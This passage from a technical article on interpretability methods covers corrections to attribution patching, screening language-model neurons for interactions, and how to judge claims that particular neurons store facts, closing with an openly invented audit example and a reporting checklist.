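which includes half of the unit's interactions with all the others. For both the AND and the OR, the size of each unit's score would then be ½, the Shapley value, rather than its true ablation effect of 1 or 0. In general, this sum gives exact Shapley values for any quadratic function. That makes it useful for dividing up a total, but not for correcting single-unit effects.

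### Learning from a few exact measurements

Another option is to measure a few units exactly and use the errors to correct the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) presents such a method, called Guided-AP. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Score all the units by attribution patching and sort them by the size of their scores into eight equal groups.
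2. Patch a small sample from each group and calculate the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median error to the estimate of every unit that hasn't been patched.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the units with the largest scores.

The method assumes that many errors have the same sign and similar size. In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons, it reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same running time to patch the highest-scoring neurons. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the highest-scoring units instead made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

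Adding the same number to every unpatched estimate doesn't change their order, though it can change which ones are furthest from zero. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gain is mainly in how accurately they estimate the sizes of the effects.

Across many prompts, the method can learn a separate correction for each unit. These corrections reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual recall, without exact measurements on the new prompts. On the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they increased the error by 52 per cent, possibly because the measurements came mostly from prompts on which a head had a large score.

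Guided-AP corrects isolated effects but not interactions. One could try the same approach on pairs by ablating both neurons in each of a sample of pairs and comparing the results with curvature estimates. This would help only if the errors in those estimates followed a pattern across pairs, which the paper doesn't test.

The paper also contains a calculation that could help to screen for interactions. To estimate each unit's own curvature, it multiplies the Hessian by a vector *z* of random +1s and −1s. If $G_{ij}$ is the curvature term for units *i* and *j*, the result for unit *i* is

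$$z_i (Gz)_i = G_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} G_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

Averaging over many random vectors leaves only $G_{ii}$. The paper treats the variation between vectors as noise, but the variance across vectors is the sum of the unit's squared interactions, which can't cancel. In the earlier example x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃, the first unit's interactions sum to 0 but their squares sum to 2. About 20 random vectors would be enough to estimate this variance to within roughly a third for every neuron at once, although this would miss the same thresholds as any other local curvature estimate.

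### Dividing a limited budget

No single method covers both the number of neurons in a large model and the range of possible interactions, so we suggest using the cheap ones to choose candidates for exact tests:

1. **Screen.** Score all the neurons by attribution patching, with slopes from both the clean and the corrupted run, and use random vectors to estimate how much each one interacts with others.
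2. **Rescore under conditions.** Ablate several sets of high-scoring neurons, one set at a time, and repeat the gradient scores to find neurons whose effects grow, as in Conditional Co-Ablation.
3. **Group.** Patch the best candidates individually, put them into groups by layer and by the sign of their effects, and ablate the groups singly and in pairs.
4. **Measure.** Test every pair in a short list from the groups that interact most, then run every combination of the few neurons that matter most.

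Here is an illustrative budget for one pair of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, counted in forward passes:

| Work | Passes |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching in both directions | 6 |
| 20 random vectors for curvature | 100 |
| Gradient scores after each of 10 ablations | 30 |
| Noising and denoising 1,000 neurons one at a time | 2,000 |
| 40 groups of 25 neurons, singly and in pairs | 820 |
| All pairs of 50 neurons, noised and denoised | 2,450 |
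| All combinations of 10 neurons | 1,024 |
| Total | 6,430 |

That is about 1.4 per cent of the compute needed to noise every neuron once. A candidate from the curvature or rescoring steps should stay on the list even if it has no effect on its own, because redundant neurons often have no individual effect. The researcher should also choose the short list using one set of prompts and report interactions measured on another, since the largest of many noisy estimates are usually too large.

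The group tests can detect interactions too small to find in any single pair. If every pair among 1,000 neurons had an interaction of 0.00001 logits, the interactions would add up to about 5 logits. But positive and negative interactions between two groups can cancel, and an interaction that occurs on only a few prompts may never appear in the sample.

The screening can miss some small circuits, such as the earlier majority vote among three early neurons. Ablating one neuron changes nothing when all three are active, and neither does restoring one when all three are inactive. The gradient and the curvature are zero in both states, so neither attribution patching nor the random vectors will find these neurons. Ablating any one of them makes the other two necessary, but the scores give no reason to choose it. Random subsets would reveal all three if they were on a short list, since each changes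 the output in half of the possible contexts, but the screening would probably have excluded them.

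## Judging a claim that knowledge sits in particular neurons

Researchers often conclude from a short list of high-scoring neurons that those neurons store a fact. This is a stronger claim than saying that the neurons affect the answer, because it implies that few other neurons could supply the fact and that the information is in these neurons' own weights rather than passing through them from earlier layers. High scores alone don't support either implication.

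### The knowledge neurons method

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each fact, they:

1. wrote several differently worded prompts, about nine on average;
2. scored the MLP neurons at the blank on each prompt by integrated gradients, with the probability of the right answer as the output;
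3. kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score on that prompt;
4. kept only the neurons that passed step 3 on most of the prompts, starting from a threshold of 70 per cent.

The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to wording or grammar rather than to the fact. It left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but Dai and colleagues largely determined that number by adjusting the threshold until the average was between two and five.

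As written, the formula moves only one neuron from 0 to its clean activation while the others stay clean, so apart from numerical error the score equals the effect of ablating that neuron alone. The code probably did something different. Moving each of BERT's 36,864 neurons separately through 20 steps on nine prompts would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations, but the search took only 13.3 seconds per fact. Moving all the neurons in a layer together would take 2,160 calculations, and two redundant neurons in the same layer would then each get half the credit. If the redundant neurons are in different layers, both get a score near zero under either version, because one supplies the effect while the other moves. The method is therefore badly suited to finding facts that several layers hold redundantly.

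Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation changed it by less than 2 per cent in either case. Facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no knowledge neurons. These results are good evidence that the method finds neurons with some specific influence. However, most of the probability remained after the ablation, and Dai and colleagues don't report how much it drops when each neuron is ablated alone, so we can't tell whether the neurons' effects add. They acknowledge that interactions between knowledge neurons remain under-explored.

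They also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors, subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none for random neurons. But editing any neuron that is strongly active on the prompt could produce the new answer, whether or not that neuron stored the old one. A better control would have been equally active neurons with low attribution scores.

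### Grammar neurons and failed edits

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't grammatically plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons reflect which words occur together, and conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

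Suppressing the number neurons changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent for editing facts through knowledge neurons in two other models. So the neurons shift probabilities but usually don't determine the answer. Other units may be redundant with them, or may add enough on their own to keep the right answer more probable than the wrong one. Telling these cases apart requires ablating the neurons and the other units together.

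Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer to change a fact. It almost always changed the answer to the edited prompt. But after they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". When they changed the answer for who treats a toothache to a lawyer, the output was still a dentist if the prompt said "tooth pain" instead.

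The toothache result is more damaging than the failure on the reversed test. Models often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B", and *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) suggests that this is because they store the two directions separately. If so, an edit could change everything the model stores in one direction and still fail the reversed test. A claim about storage should therefore specify the direction.

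A successful edit doesn't show where the original fact is stored either. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, make the model attend too strongly to the edited content, which suppresses redundant pathways without erasing them.

### Neuron-level evidence since then

Later studies of single neurons have had mixed results. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023), zeroing ten neurons chosen for each prompt cut the right answer's probability from 7.1 to 3.4 per cent in GPT-2 large, and from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent in Llama-7B. The effect is large for ten neurons, but it comes from zeroing all ten together, and roughly half the probability remains.

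In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) got the opposite result in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Applying the method of Dai and colleagues to 20 prompts about different facts, Balogh found that eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 together raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons route signals that attention has already supplied. If all 20 had positive scores, the result would imply a strong interaction, since removing each one alone should lower the probability. If the ranking ignored signs, the top 20 may have included neurons that reduce the right answer's probability. The study covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT.

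The strongest recent case for localisation concerns people and places rather than single facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond consistently to one entity across varied prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of the top candidates for 200 well-known entities were in the first six layers. Multiplying the "Obama" neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but left the score for Trump at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect.

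Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in each question with "X", gave X an average entity's activations, and switched on the original entity's neuron. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3 per cent of questions, compared with 1.8 per cent when they switched on another entity's neuron.

Both halves of the experiment are more favourable to the claim than ordinary patching. Multiplying an activation by −3 moves it four times as far as zeroing it, so the test shows that the neuron can block recall, but not how much recall normally depends on it. For the injection, Yona and colleagues chose the strength separately for each entity and used only neurons that had passed the first test. The effects were also weaker in the six other models. The wrong-neuron control is still convincing, but an early neuron that identifies Obama and provides input to many later units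 would produce these results without storing who Obama's wife is.

*SCAN* (2026) found that features selected for facts in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B are also concentrated in both shallow and middle-to-deep layers.

### Windows of layers

Much of the evidence that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers comes from causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Causal tracing is a form of denoising. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer predicts the right answer. The researcher then restores clean activations in part of the model and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back. Meng and colleagues restored several adjacent MLP layers at a time and found that recovery peaked in the early-middle layers at the subject's last token.

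Zhang and Nanda checked how much of this peak depends on restoring the layers together. In GPT-2 XL, they restored each MLP layer separately, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the joint effects:

| Layers in the window | Peak joint effect divided by peak summed effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Restoring the layers one at a time produced only a weak peak, around layer 15, so the layers' effects on probability aren't additive. Because this is denoising, a joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects means a positive, AND-like interaction on balance. Zhang and Nanda suggest this could happen because the layers carry out a computation together that none can do alone, or because restoring the whole window stops corrupted information from re-entering through the layers next to a restored one.

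A third possibility is that the probability scale explains much of the 1.75. Suppose two tokens compete, the logit difference starts at −4, and each of five layers adds 0.25 to it. One layer alone raises the right answer's probability by 0.5 percentage points, and all five together raise it by 4.2 points. That is 1.7 times the sum of the separate effects, although the layers are perfectly additive in logits. Scale is unlikely to explain everything, since Zhang and Nanda report that windows typically gave at least 20 per cent more than the sum of the separate effects, across metrics that included the logit difference.

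The height of the peak also depends on the corruption method. Zhang and Nanda found that it was two to five times as high when they added noise as when they replaced the subject with a similar one. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use.

The ratios don't show which layers interact, or how. Chains and redundant layers would pull the joint effect below the sum of the single-layer effects, so a ratio above 1 is the net result after any such reductions. A five-layer window in GPT-2 XL contains 32,000 neurons, so a peak there is weak support for a claim about four of them. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

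Windows of adjacent layers can also miss combinations of layers that are further apart. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, let only selected layers process the subject, and gave the skipped layers activations from a different subject. Using 2,000 facts per model, they searched for paths, meaning sets of layers that together produce the right answer but fail to if any one of them is removed. A fact can have several such paths of different lengths:

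| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts whose path skips at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a second, different path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Recall usually needed several layers, and for most facts a second set of layers would also work. This may explain an earlier finding that the best layers to edit are often not the ones that causal tracing identifies. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes any step the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored. They don't know whether the model uses the second set in an ordinary run, or only when an experiment forces it to.

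### Insufficient alone, but additive

In that search, a layer counts as necessary if the model stops giving the right answer without it. It's tempting to read this as an AND between the layers, but additive contributions can produce the same result. Chughtai and colleagues give a toy example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias subtracts 1.5:

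| Number divisible by | Logit for "true" minus logit for "false" | Model answers "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 only | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 only | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 |

The interaction is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0 when measured in logits, but 1 when measured by the model's answer, as in a pure AND. Neither part is sufficient alone because neither is large enough to overcome the bias, but each contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present.

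Chughtai and colleagues argue that factual recall works largely like this. They studied Pythia-2.8b on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the names of many countries.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
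- MLP layers raise many countries, with no preference for the right one.

"Italy" scores highest because it is the word that all of them raise. The subject heads' mistakes support this account. A head that retrieves sports still raises "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from, so it doesn't need the relation to be about sports. Replacing the activations of the main relation heads with ones from prompts about other subjects didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that those heads don't depend on the subject.

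This is an alternative to explanations based on AND gates, and researchers should rule it out before claiming an interaction. But much of the evidence consists of direct logit contributions, which are additive in any transformer once the normaliser is fixed. The subject heads also read a representation of the subject that earlier layers built, and the relation affects where some of these heads attend. Contributions at the last token can therefore be additive even if the neurons that feed into them interact strongly. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset and reported preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

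### An audit of four neurons

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher claims that four neurons store the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Neuron A is in layer 6, B and C are in layer 12, and D is in layer 20. The output measure is the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney". It is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −2.0 on a corrupted prompt that asks about New Zealand, so the total effect to explain is 6.0.

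| Neurons | Drop when noised | Gain when denoised |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A and B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C and D | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All four | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The four neurons interact, even though their separate drops sum to 2.9, exactly the joint drop. A and B have a joint-ablation difference of +1.8, which indicates redundancy, and C and D have one of −1.2. The other pairs are additive, so interactions among three or more neurons must contribute the −0.6 that brings the total to zero. Someone who looked only at the single drops would have discarded A and B, the pair with the largest effect.

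In the denoising test, restoring B's clean activation alone raises the measure by 1.9, so B carries the signal in the clean run, not only when A is disrupted. Restoring either C or D raises the measure almost as much as restoring both, which fits a chain in which C acts mainly through D. If C and D formed an AND, restoring only one would do little. Restoring all four neurons raises the measure from −2.0 to 1.5, enough for the model to prefer "Canberra". But noising all four only lowers it from 4.0 to 1.1, so the model still prefers "Canberra".

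**Rescoring after removal.** With all four neurons noised, the researcher scores the others again. The effect of neuron E, in layer 24, has grown from 0.1 to 0.7. This increase accounts for the missing 0.6 and means the original list was incomplete. Noising E as well still leaves the measure at 0.4, so these five neurons aren't the only source of the answer.

The researcher noises 200 random sets of four neurons from the same layers, with similar activations. The largest drop is 0.4, which rules out general damage as the cause of the 2.9 drop. The researcher also noises A to D on other facts. The logit differences for other countries' capitals hardly change, but the one for Australia's official language falls by 1.6. The neurons therefore seem to carry information about Australia in general rather than its capital in particular, much like the entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B.

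**Held-out paraphrases.** The joint drop averages 1.9 on eight phrasings that weren't used to choose the neurons. It is only 0.1 on the reversed prompt "Canberra is the capital of", where the right answer is "Australia". The effect survives rewording, though the estimate from the original prompts was too high, and it doesn't extend to the reversed fact.

Other results would have led to other conclusions:

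| Test | Outcome | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | Large drop | The output depends on this neuron while the others are intact |
| | Little change | The neuron is idle, redundant or has effects that cancel |
| Joint effect | Above the sum | Redundancy on balance, if every neuron helps the answer |
| | Below the sum | An AND, a chain, or compensation by other units |
| | Equal to the sum | Additivity, or interactions that cancel |
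| Denoising | Answer returns | These activations are enough on the corrupted prompt |
| | Answer doesn't return | The neurons need other information that is still corrupted |
| Rescoring | Another unit's effect grows | The list is incomplete |
| | No unit's effect grows | No single unit takes over, though a redundant group might |
| Random sets | Similar drop | The effect isn't specific to the chosen neurons |
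| | Much smaller drop | General damage doesn't explain the effect |
| Held-out paraphrases | Similar drop | The effect doesn't depend on the original wording |
| | Much smaller drop | The neurons respond to wording, or selection inflated the effect |

At a minimum, a report that attributes a fact to particular neurons should contain:

- the neurons, token positions, baseline and output measure, and how the researcher chose the neurons and from how many candidates;
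- the single, pairwise and joint effects from both noising and denoising, with confidence intervals and the total effect for comparison;
- how often the model's top answer changes;
- the largest changes in other units' effects after removal of the whole set;
- the results for matched random sets, for unrelated facts and for other facts about the same subject;
- the results on prompts that played no part in the selection.

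Testing every combination of four neurons in both directions takes 32 forward passes per pair of prompts, so the amount of compute is no reason to leave out pairs of neurons.

In the example, the researcher could report that these four neurons supply about half of the logit difference on the original prompts and less on new ones, that A and B are redundant, that C acts mostly through D, and that at least one other neuron partly compensates when the four are removed. The results don't support the claim that the four neurons store the fact, because the model can answer without them and they also affect its recall of other facts about Australia. Patching their activations also can't show whether the information comes from their own weights or from earlier layers.
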